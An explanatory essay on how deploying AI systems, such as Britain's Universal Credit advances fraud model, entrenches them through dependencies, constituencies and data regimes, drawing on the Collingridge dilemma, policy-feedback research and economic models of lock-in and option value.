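# How deployed AI systems shape later decisions about AI

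## How putting AI into use can limit later choices about it

Deployment means putting an AI system into regular use on real people, cases or tasks. Regulators, legislators, agencies and courts often decide only afterwards whether to restrict, change, replace or withdraw the system, or leave it alone. By then, offices have arranged their work around it, some people gain from it while others lose, and some of the evidence on whether it works comes from its own use. Working out how strongly early deployment limits later decisions, and by what means, takes political science and economics as much as machine learning.

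### A fraud score after five years

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a benefits agency buys software that scores every new claim for fraud risk. Officers who used to read through the claims and pick out the odd ones now open only those with the highest scores. Five years later, a legislative committee considers whether to abolish the score.

Most of the officers who screened claims by hand have retired or moved to other jobs, and nobody has trained successors. The vendor wants its contract renewed and sends people to testify. Several managers built their reputations by introducing the fraud score, and they defend it, some of them sincerely, because fraud losses fell in those years. The committee then asks for the case files, which mainly record fraud in the claims that the score flagged for staff to check.

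Suppose the agency gets 100,000 claims a year and 2,000 of them are fraudulent. The score flags 5,000 claims, and staff find fraud in 500 of those. The other 1,500 fraudulent claims are paid and recorded as ordinary claims. From the files alone, the committee cannot tell whether the score caught 500 of 2,000 frauds or 500 of 600. If the score flags one group of claimants disproportionately, the files will also show more fraud in that group, because staff checked the others less. The agency could have avoided this with a holdout, a random group of claims that staff check whatever the score, but few people think of that in the first year.

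Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and offers new claimants a repayable advance to live on until their first payment arrives. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, put suspected fraud in advances at about 100,000 claims over eighteen months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department brought in controls, including, from 2021, a machine-learning model that scores requests for advances and sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them.

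Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, looked at what five years of this had produced. The department estimates that fraud in advances fell to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, and to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. Little of the fall came directly from the model. The department's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, because staff rejected about 7,000 requests that it had flagged. That is roughly 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. When journalists asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model, the department did not say.

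The model remains in use. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing another model in November 2026 to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff again making every decision.

### Dependencies, constituencies and data regimes

The invented agency's missing officers are an example of a *dependency*, which is reliance on a system that makes removing it more disruptive than never having adopted it. If the agency had never bought the score, it would still have its officers. Now it must recruit and train new ones while claimants wait.

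The British department seems less dependent on its model. Trendall reports that before the model, every applicant for an advance had to attend a face-to-face meeting. Bringing those meetings back would take a great deal of staff time and delay money that people need for rent and food. But the department had opened online applications before it had the model, so the website may have done more than the model to end the meetings. Employees still decide every flagged request, so if the department switched the model off, it would still have people who know how to judge requests but would lack a way to choose which ones to show them.

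People depend more heavily on a new system when it has removed something the alternative needed to work. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Google's Chrome browser. Volunteers maintained filter lists that browser extensions used to block content. After Google redesigned the interface for extensions, the lists still existed, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Anyone who wanted the old arrangement back would have had to rebuild what it depended on.

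Dependency also lets a supplier charge more. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) treats lock-in to an AI supplier as a switching cost, the economic term for what a customer must spend to leave. If leaving would cost an agency £10 million, the supplier can worsen its terms by nearly that much before leaving becomes the cheaper option. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the British public sector was dependent on a few large technology suppliers and that the government was "worryingly comfortable" about it.

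A *constituency* is a group that has a stake in whether a system survives or is removed and can act on it politically. The vendor and the managers form one. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the wider pattern in which an existing policy changes the politics of later policy. No vendor argues for the British model in public, but DWP does. It defended the model's continued operation as "a reasonable and proportionate fraud prevention control" in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment from July 2025. A spokesperson later said the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk, but did not say better than what, at least in the part Trendall quotes.

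Deployment also creates opponents. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which published *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, obtained internal documents on the model and accused the department of going to court to keep details of its data risks secret. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, pressed for years for publication of the fairness findings. Neither group had this model to campaign against in 2020. The groups that form around a system can make it hard to remove or hard to keep, so counting only its defenders misjudges how deployment affects later choices.

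The case files are part of the *data regime*, which covers what an organisation records about a system and its subjects, who holds those records, and how the system's use has altered them. The British case has problems in all three areas. The department holds so little data on claimants' protected characteristics, the traits on which equality law forbids discrimination, that in its 2025 assessment it could fully measure possible bias only for age. It found that claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be flagged and less likely to be flagged correctly. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The department has also withheld detail in 17 fields of the model's official transparency record, saying that fraudsters could use it, which is a fair reason but still leaves outsiders without the information.

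UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions trained its model on past claimant data and fraud referrals. The department now plans to retrain the model. Unless it also uses cases chosen in some other way, the new training data will include referrals that the old model prompted. Machine-learning theorists call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts.

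This problem has already come up in Parliament. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that in October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion investigators upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, gave no figures and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may well be true, since the advances model sends requests to staff for review, but it did not help an MP trying to find out what such models do and whom they affect.

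Dependencies, constituencies and poor data regimes limit later decisions in different ways, and one way to tell which limit applies is to ask what would lift it. Dependencies make a choice expensive, which a large enough budget can solve, while constituencies make it politically hard, which takes a majority to overcome. A poor data regime leaves decision-makers uninformed. Neither money nor a majority can recover a comparison group that nobody kept, though a legislature can require one for the future and wait for the results.

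Dependence on a system almost always favours keeping it, whereas a committee that cannot tell whether a score works may as easily abolish a good one as keep a bad one. In practice, ignorance tends to favour the existing system, because the burden of proof usually falls on the people who want change. Ignorance also makes the other limits harder to check. When nobody has published what a system costs, for example, it is difficult to dispute a manager's warning that removing it would be ruinously expensive.

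### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known general statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But, he wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

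Collingridge used the car as an example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could have changed the design and use of cars fairly easily, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later, everyone could see the damage, but too many other things depended on the car as it was. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment, in which other technologies adapt to the first, so changing it means changing many of them too.

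The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps entrench the technology, so a regulator who waits for evidence of its effects will find that evidence harder to act on.

Collingridge also proposed a way to deal with the dilemma, which people who cite it often leave out. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that he never called it insurmountable. He thought better forecasting was hopeless, since people choose early technologies without knowing what could happen, let alone how likely it is. So he asked how to make decisions that people can correct. He called a decision highly *corrigible* if people can discover a mistake quickly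 and cheaply, and if the damage is small and can be undone at little expense. He advised keeping several options open, preferring options with low fixed costs, and choosing systems whose performance suffers little from error. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle.

By those physical measures, a fraud score is very easy to correct, because an engineer could switch it off in an afternoon. Whatever keeps it in use lies outside the software, in staffing, contracts, reputations and files.

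Collingridge also described a problem similar to the one with the files, which he called the hedging circle. He argued that energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and built supply to match. Consumers then used more energy because it was plentiful, which made the forecast look right.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, a kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted, and when a problem is urgent, a less flexible approach may be better. Croy replies that ignorance is seldom total. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could foresee far more about it than anyone could have foreseen about the car in 1908. He concludes that developers should keep at least some corrigible options among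 those they pursue, rather than insist that every technology be corrigible.

This seems right, and the fraud score fits it. Even before the five years of use, people could suspect that a model trained on past referrals might flag some groups too often. The agency could have checked a random sample by hand from the first day at little cost. It is much harder to decide how much an agency should spend on heavier precautions, such as keeping a full team of manual screeners on standby.

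Collingridge's dilemma also depends on an overly hopeful assumption, that knowledge of a technology's effects eventually arrives. In Britain, some did. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis, released to the Public Law Project under freedom of information rules, that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. MPs received an assessment of the fraud detection model's effectiveness only in July 2026, about five years after its launch, with DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Where a system shapes its own records, a legislature can face both of Collingridge's problems at once, because the system has become hard to change while its harms are still uncertain.

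### Path dependence, lock-in and reversibility

*Path dependence* is the process by which earlier choices change how difficult or likely later ones are. Nearly everything is path-dependent to some degree, so calling something path-dependent is not very informative. *Lock-in* is a narrower term for a state in which an arrangement persists because leaving it is too difficult or expensive, even when people know of a better one. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists keep because they have all learned it, although economists still dispute whether any rival layout is better. Similarly, an old AI system may survive because it is locked in or because it is good, and its survival alone does not show which.

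Definitions of lock-in vary. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term only when a past choice has put the alternatives effectively out of reach, not when it has only made them too expensive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists the usual causes of lock-in: coordination among users, money already spent, organisational routines, governance arrangements, and sometimes small accidents. These often matter more than technical superiority.

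*Reversibility* is the degree to which people can undo a decision quickly, cheaply and completely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) grades the reversibility of fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain advanced AI. Barnett judges five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, since nobody can recall every copy. He rates society's dependence on AI and public support for it as difficult to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. These are one researcher's judgements, unsupported by measurements, and they concern the restraint of AI development as a whole. They still show why "irreversible" is too imprecise a term. For example, an agency can delete its fraud score but still be unable to rehire the people who did the work before.

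These constraints are not necessarily bad. If the score catches fraud fairly and gets honest claimants their money sooner, the difficulty of removing it protects them from a minister who wants to scrap it as a political gesture. Safeguards can also become hard to remove. The British rule that an employee makes the final decision has its own staff and routines, so abolishing it would be awkward for much the same reasons as abolishing the model. Whether a limit on later choices is welcome depends on what it preserves and whether anyone can still find out if that is worth preserving.

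Several kinds of evidence help show how strong these limits are, and none can replace the others. Theory can show that a limit would arise under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Measurements of systems in use can show the size of the effect, but only where someone kept the right records. Experiments that take AI away from people can isolate a cause, though usually over weeks rather than years. Historical cases show the whole sequence of events, including the politics, but researchers tend to pick memorable ones. Surveys record what people say they want, which often differs from what legislatures do.

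## How policies create their own supporters and opponents

In the invented benefits agency, the managers who defend the fraud score had no stake in such software until the agency bought it. Political scientists have studied for decades how policies create supporters in this way, mostly in pensions, health insurance and farm support. E. E. Schattschneider, who studied how Congress set tariffs, wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". For example, a tariff on imported sugar makes it more profitable to grow sugar at home, so more farmers plant it and then lobby Congress to keep the tariff.

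For a long time, most of Schattschneider's colleagues went on studying policy as a result of politics and rarely as a cause. That had begun to change by the time *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviewed the newer research and classified the ways a policy could affect later politics.

### Resources and interpretations

Pierson separated two mechanisms. A policy has *resource effects* when it hands out money, jobs or powers and gives people reasons to act in particular ways. It has *interpretive effects* when it changes people's beliefs about things like what government is good at or who their allies are. Either can affect officials, organised groups or the general public.

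The pensions that Congress paid to Union veterans after the American Civil War created both supporters and opponents. Once Congress had loosened the rules, veterans organised to demand more. Meanwhile, influential middle-class reformers saw the pensions as a scandal of political patronage and concluded that the federal government should not run similar programmes. Pierson, drawing on the work of the sociologist Theda Skocpol, reports that their opposition held back federal social spending until the 1930s.

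A policy can also help a group recruit people who would otherwise let somebody else pay for its lobbying. Sweden put trade unions in charge of unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join a union. AARP, the main American organisation for older people, attracted members by selling health insurance. When Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, AARP sold policies to cover what Medicare left out.

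Some policies become hard to change even when no lobby defends them. Under Social Security, the US public pension, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If Congress moved everyone to private savings, one generation would have to pay twice, once for its parents' pensions and once for its own. Pierson argues that this made large-scale privatisation unthinkable for Ronald Reagan. Labour and Conservative governments in Britain had kept replacing each other's plans, so the country had no mature earnings-related scheme, and Margaret Thatcher was able to shift much more pension provision to the private sector.

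*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains such cases with a more general idea. A process has *increasing returns* when each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. In the earlier article, Pierson had taken four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, the advantage of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will keep doing it.

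A standard mathematical illustration of self-reinforcement uses an urn with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn is now two-thirds red, so the next ball is more likely to be red too. After a thousand draws the mix hardly changes, but nobody could have predicted at the start where it would settle. Politics is less mechanical, since people can notice that an outcome is reinforcing itself and object to it.

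### How Social Security gained its defenders

The best-documented case of policy feedback on the public is Social Security. Older Americans were once poor and took little part in politics. According to Harvard Magazine, men in the early twentieth century generally worked as long as they could and then relied on family or charity. Congress created Social Security in 1935, but for years the programme did little to change this.

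Its original design was politically weak. Workers began paying the tax in 1937, but monthly benefits were not due until 1942 (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013, *The Struggle to Remake Politics*). A rival programme for poor older people paid out immediately and was more popular. In 1939 Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940, made them more generous and added benefits for surviving dependants. Supporters still worried in the mid-1940s that the programme might not last, and Congress strengthened it again in 1950.

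The political scientist Andrea Campbell, in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, traces what happened as the programme grew. By the 1970s it covered nearly all older Americans and kept almost all recipients out of poverty. Campbell argues that this raised their political participation in three ways:

- A steady income and retirement from work gave them the means and the time to take part, and Medicare improved their health.
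- Their living standards now visibly depended on what the government did, so they paid more attention to it.
- By using age to decide who got a pension, the government gave very different people something in common. Parties and groups such as AARP could then appeal to them as a bloc.

By the early 1980s older people had overtaken younger ones in voting, giving money to campaigns and contacting elected officials. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to cut Social Security benefits for people who retired early and to delay increases for inflation. Older people sent Congress a great many letters, and the proposals soon failed. Two decades later older people fought George W. Bush's plan to privatise part of Social Security.

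This timing fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Older people in 1981 were better educated than older people in 1950, and educated people vote more whatever their pension. Campbell finds better evidence by comparing older people with one another. Richer Americans usually participate more in politics, but when Social Security was at issue, older people on low and middle incomes were more likely than wealthy ones to vote, donate and write to their representatives. They depended on the programme for a larger share of their income. If education or wealth explained the rise in participation, richer pensioners should have been more active on this issue too.

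It is harder to show that their activity saved the programme. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives in 1981 and might have blocked the cuts even if nobody had written a letter. Still, by then the programme had helped to create a large group of voters whom any politician proposing cuts had to worry about.

### Policies that build no support, or lose it

Social Security is also unusually likely to create supporters, because it pays a large, regular sum to tens of millions of people who know where the money comes from. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that many reforms never gain such a group of supporters.

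A policy can fail to create supporters because legislators spread its benefits too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to test intensive aid in about a dozen poor cities. To win enough votes, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. No city got enough to have much stake in the programme, and a few years later the government folded it into another one.

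Reformers may also leave in place the institutions that their opponents can use to undo a reform. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left the procedures for writing tax law unchanged, and lobbyists used those procedures to bring the breaks back. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, by contrast, it abolished the board that had protected them from competition, so the airlines could not easily get the old rules back.

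People can also turn against a policy that would benefit them. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare and charged the richest older people up to $800 a year extra to help pay for it. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain the most, and about a year later Congress repealed the law. Medicare had a well-organised constituency, but it didn't accept every addition to the programme.

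Patashnik and Zelizer also cite research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a US spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years. At that rate, nearly one programme in ten ends within the decade, which is common enough that the survival of the rest needs explaining.

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver (2015) went further and asked how a policy can erode its own support. They called this *self-undermining* feedback and described three ways for it to happen. All of them could affect the invented fraud score:

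- The policy imposes losses that nobody expected on groups that are already organised. Landlords' associations, for instance, might find that the score delays their tenants' rent.
- Politicians look for losses to publicise, because voters usually react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. A few honest claimants left without food money could outweigh a large saving that nobody sees.
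- Better alternatives appear. If another agency starts catching as much fraud by checking bank records, the score loses its best argument.

Larsen (2019) explains in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* that one school of political scientists calls feedback "positive" when it keeps a policy stable, while another calls the same feedback "negative". The terms "self-reinforcing" and "self-undermining" avoid this confusion.

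Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, likewise treat self-reinforcement as only one of several possible futures for a policy. Some policies never take hold, and others unravel later. This is a useful correction to a literature that grew largely out of studies of successes, which can overstate how often programmes gain strong defenders.

### How large the effects are

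Larsen tried to get around this problem with a review that collected 578 estimates from 65 published studies of how specific policies affected people's political attitudes or participation.

Larsen could compare 451 of these estimates with their standard errors. Researchers usually want an estimate to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, a threshold that chance alone would reach only about one time in twenty if the policy had no effect. The median ratio was 1.62, so more than half of the estimates fell short.

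Larsen could put 94 estimates on a common scale, and their average size was 0.13. This means that when a policy differed by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), people's attitudes or participation differed by 0.13 standard deviations. If nothing else were involved, the policy would account for less than 2 per cent of the variation between people. The largest effect was 0.73. Effects on participation were roughly 0.1 larger than effects on general political attitudes, which agrees with what Campbell had concluded from reading the studies.

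Larsen found no sign that policies affect people more when they have direct personal experience of them. This goes against the theory and what researchers had expected.

Most of the studies surveyed people only once, even though feedback is supposed to build up over years. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a policy from whatever led a place or person to get it. Oregon provided a cleaner test in 2008, when it used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that Medicaid raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7 per cent, but the effect soon faded. A policy's effect on the public can therefore be too brief to protect the programme ten years later.

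The review also left out unpublished work, which probably contains more null results, so the true average may be lower still. But Larsen looked only at individual members of the public, and an average of 0.13 among survey respondents doesn't show how a trade association behaves when a government threatens its members' main source of income. For AI, feedback through organized groups of this kind may well matter more.

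### Groups that form around a tool

Some groups form around a policy's method, unlike veterans and pensioners, who wanted money and did not much care how the government delivered it. Political scientists use the term *instrument constituency* for people who share an interest in a particular policy tool, whatever it is used for. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons developed the idea in a study of emissions trading, in which governments issue tradable permits to pollute. The economists, consultants, officials and traders who work with permits may disagree about how far pollution should fall, but they all have a reason to want more permit markets.

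Filgueiras (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, applies the concept to AI in government and argues that AI changes how officials learn about a problem, as well as automating existing tasks. Predictive policing software, for example, sends officers to places that a model has picked from past data, and so shapes the situations in which they make their own choices. As modelling enters every stage of policy, from identifying a problem to evaluating the result, it creates new work for instrument constituencies and new kinds of policy advice.

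If this is right, data scientists whose careers depend on a department using AI have an advantage that many other constituencies lack, because a minister who doubts the department's systems may have to ask them for advice. Few other people can judge the systems, whereas a minister with doubts about a permit market can ask analysts who have no connection to it. The data scientists might still give honest advice, and they might be the first to notice that a model is bad, but they are more likely to recommend a better model than to recommend not using one. Filgueiras makes a conceptual argument, however, and does not measure how often any of this happens.

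Filgueiras also recalls an old theory of decision-making in organisations, in which people have solutions before they have problems to apply them to. This might describe Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which tested a second model after its advances model. Or the department may have found another area where it was losing money to fraud. Telling which would require knowing who proposed the second model and what alternatives they considered.

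### Which parts of the theory fit AI

According to Pierson's review, which draws on Douglas Arnold's work on Congress, the public reacts to a policy only if its effects are *visible* and *traceable*. People must notice the effects and be able to connect them to a government action and to somebody they can reward or punish. It also helps if those affected can talk to one another. Dairy farmers share an occupation and soon hear about a change in milk prices, while people who lose disability payments may never meet anyone else in the same position.

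People affected by a fraud score are unlikely to organise for or against it without outside help. Honest claimants who are paid on time don't know whether a model played any part. Those who wait longer notice the delay but may not learn the cause, and they have no easy way to find others whom the same model flagged. In Britain, a campaign group and a legal charity organised the opposition to the advances model.

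When the use of an AI system is hidden, the politics around it is left to those who can see that use. Pierson makes a similar point about tax breaks, which escape the yearly scrutiny that ordinary spending gets and tend to benefit small, wealthy groups. A vendor knows exactly how much income it would lose if an agency dropped its system. Because the vendor keeps all of that income, it doesn't have to persuade thousands of people to share the cost of defending it. If the agency also relies on the vendor for information and skilled staff, the vendor gets a hearing that claimants do not. This part of the theory applies very well to AI.

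Rules that cover many industries may also unite their opponents. In the early 1970s, US regulatory laws began to apply across the economy instead of to one industry at a time. David Vogel, whose history Pierson quotes, found that this made executives in unrelated businesses more aware of their common interests, and they founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable. General AI rules could have the same effect because they apply to banks, hospitals and retailers as well as AI companies.

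Trained users are less certain to defend an AI system. Employees who have spent years learning to work with one lose something if it is withdrawn, but programmers can often switch to another AI model within days, while pensioners have no rival product to replace Social Security. Such users have good reason to oppose a general ban on AI tools and much less reason to defend any one system. Under this theory, a regulator would therefore be more likely to succeed in withdrawing a single dangerous model than in restricting a whole category.

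AI systems differ from the cases behind the theory mainly because private companies deploy them. Legislatures don't vote to release chatbots, and people who find a chatbot useful credit the company. Private benefits can still shape politics. Jacob Hacker showed that employer-provided health insurance and pensions in the US have affected what reformers could do about public ones. But people seem to respond less when they do not see the government's role in a benefit. The US health reform of 2010 let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26. The provision was popular and widely used, but Jacqueline Chattopadhyay found no increase in voter turnout among these young adults, possibly because the insurance still looked like something their parents had bought.

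When a government restricts a product that people already use, they notice immediately and know whom to blame. The restriction could create a constituency that hardly existed before, much as the proposed pension cuts of 1981 set off a surge of letters from pensioners. Chatbot users would probably be a weaker constituency than pensioners, because they have no common age, workplace or income, most have less at stake, and many could switch to another product. A burst of anger seems likely, but lasting organisation would probably need someone to pay for it, most obviously the AI companies.

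AI's opponents may sometimes be easier to organise than its supporters. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, which uses the same US health reform as its test case, starts from the expectation that burdens such as taxes and restrictions produce feedback, as benefits do. Illustrators or translators who lose work to AI know what happened to them, and they already share an occupation and often a professional association. This makes them more like the dairy farmers than AI's users are. Polls and elections since AI came into wide use provide a partial check on this.

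### What would count against the theory

A theory that includes both self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedback can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because rising support for a system counts as reinforcement and falling support as undermining. To test the theory, researchers have to predict which groups' support will change and in which direction.

Neither a system's survival nor a lack of conflict over it shows whether it persists because of lock-in or because it works well. Pierson notes that lock-in often ends debate because nobody bothers to propose an alternative that has become impractical, but people also have little reason to propose replacing a system that works well.

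The order of events matters because managers who defend a fraud score may have always liked such software and pushed the agency to buy it. In that case, their support led to the deployment, and the theory that deployment creates supporters has cause and effect backwards. Researchers could compare offices that adopted the same system at different times for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of it, such as the date an old contract expired. If, after several years, staff and managers in the early offices were no more supportive of the system than those in offices still waiting for it, the theory would have failed where it should be most likely to hold.

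A second test compares systems by length of use. If policy feedback matters, vendors and staff should resist more strongly when an agency withdraws a system after ten years than after one, even where replacing it would cost the same. If they resisted equally, policy feedback would add little to dependency and cost as an explanation of why systems are hard to withdraw. The theory could also be tested among the public if a government restricted a popular AI product. Regular users should oppose the restriction more than similar people who never used the product, and should still hold the restriction against the government at the next election.

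## Economic models of regulating a technology as its industry grows

Pierson borrowed the idea of increasing returns from economists, who began to model its effect on competition between technologies in the 1980s. More recently, some economists have added to such models a regulator who must decide how fast a technology may spread before anyone knows how harmful it is.

### The keyboard dispute

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, competing for the same buyers. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each choice is final. Every purchase of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers, whatever their taste.

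Suppose people who prefer technology A value it at 10 and technology B at 8, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once B is more than 20 buyers ahead, even these people choose B, so B's lead can only grow. When the lead is 21, a government could get them to choose A with a subsidy of just over 0.1 each. When the lead is 1,000, the subsidy has to exceed 98 each. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that an economy can settle on an inferior technology this way, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily move it to a better one.

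*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the famous example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters on his typewriter by trial and error so that its metal typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY layout, and some rival designs had no typebars to jam. The inventors of touch typing then built it around QWERTY. Typists wanted to learn the layout that employers already had, and employers wanted that layout because typists already knew it. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

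David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak, a rival layout, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. But *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that Dvorak was better.

Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* also defends Sholes. Typebars were most likely to jam when a typist struck two neighbouring ones in quick succession, so Kay counted how often this would happen in typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington. It would happen about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak, and once every 14 with an alphabetical layout. QWERTY was hardly an accident, though it may not be the best layout for a keyboard without typebars.

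The dispute also led Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, to distinguish three kinds of lasting early choice. Many last for decades and do no harm. Others turn out badly in ways that nobody could have known, which they call regrettable but not inefficient. They see a market failure only where people knew of a better course and did not take it, or could still switch at a profit and do not. They expect this to be rare, because somebody can usually make money by fixing it. In a later survey, *Path Dependence* (1998), they found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

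A benefits agency is one of those contexts, because no official keeps the savings from replacing a poor fraud-scoring system. Regulators also have good reason to worry about mistakes that nobody could have known about, because they must decide in advance how much to spend on being able to correct them. The QWERTY keyboard is weak evidence that markets choose badly, but the criticism does not undermine David's observation that machines are easier to change than trained people.

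### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to choose between options when one is irreversible and better information will arrive later. Arrow and Fisher's example was wild land that somebody wants to develop. The owner cannot restore the wilderness after building on it, but by waiting can decide later with more knowledge. That option has value, which a calculation that compares only average costs and benefits leaves out.

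In an invented example, an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case the second period brings a loss of 40 instead. An agency that deploys the system at once will know by the end of the first period whether it is harmful. A pilot would reveal this too, but the agency would give up the first period's benefit.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
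|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, withdrawal costs 5 | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 | 15.5 |
| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 | 5 |
| Run a pilot first | 0 + 0.7 × 10 | 7 |

Even if withdrawal is impossible, deploying now is better than doing nothing. A committee that asked only whether the benefits exceed the harms on average would therefore approve deployment, and would be 2 worse off than if it had waited. If withdrawal costs little, waiting is 8.5 worse than deploying now. Deploying now and waiting are equally good when withdrawal costs about 33, more than three periods' benefit.

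Withdrawal can also be technically easy and still fail politically. Suppose withdrawing the system lowers the payoff by only 5, but someone blocks the withdrawal with probability q. Deploying now is then worth 15.5 − 10.5q, so waiting is better only if q is above about 0.81. That seems to favour deployment, but the threshold depends heavily on how bad the harm could be. If the harmful second-period payoff were −100 instead of −40, waiting would be better once q passed 0.30.

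Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should find the case for keeping governments' options open overwhelmingly strong. The arithmetic supports them for very large harms, but the burden of keeping an option open could easily exceed its value for a system like a fraud score, which an agency might be able to drop without much trouble.

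### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. In their model a sector should switch when

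yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current estimated probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which a coming disaster strikes, η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and L is the present value of what a stuck sector loses. In the main example, the starting values are μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and η = 0.5, so a sector that adopts immediately has about a 0.5 per cent chance each year of getting stuck with a harmful technology. Each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly. After twenty such years, μ has fallen from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and more sectors can safely switch.

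Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. A better technology should spread more slowly, because damage in the model is proportional to capability. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

The longer delay depends heavily on the numbers Acemoglu and Lensman chose. They discount the future at 4 per cent a year, and in the faster case the damage grows at 3.8 per cent a year, so a permanent harm counts for 500 times its first-year size, compared with about 71 times in the slower case. They also assume in this example that damage in every sector at least equals what the new technology produces there. Where damage is smaller, they find faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

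In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax on AI would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) likewise finds that an unregulated market is unlikely to manage the risks in the best way for society.

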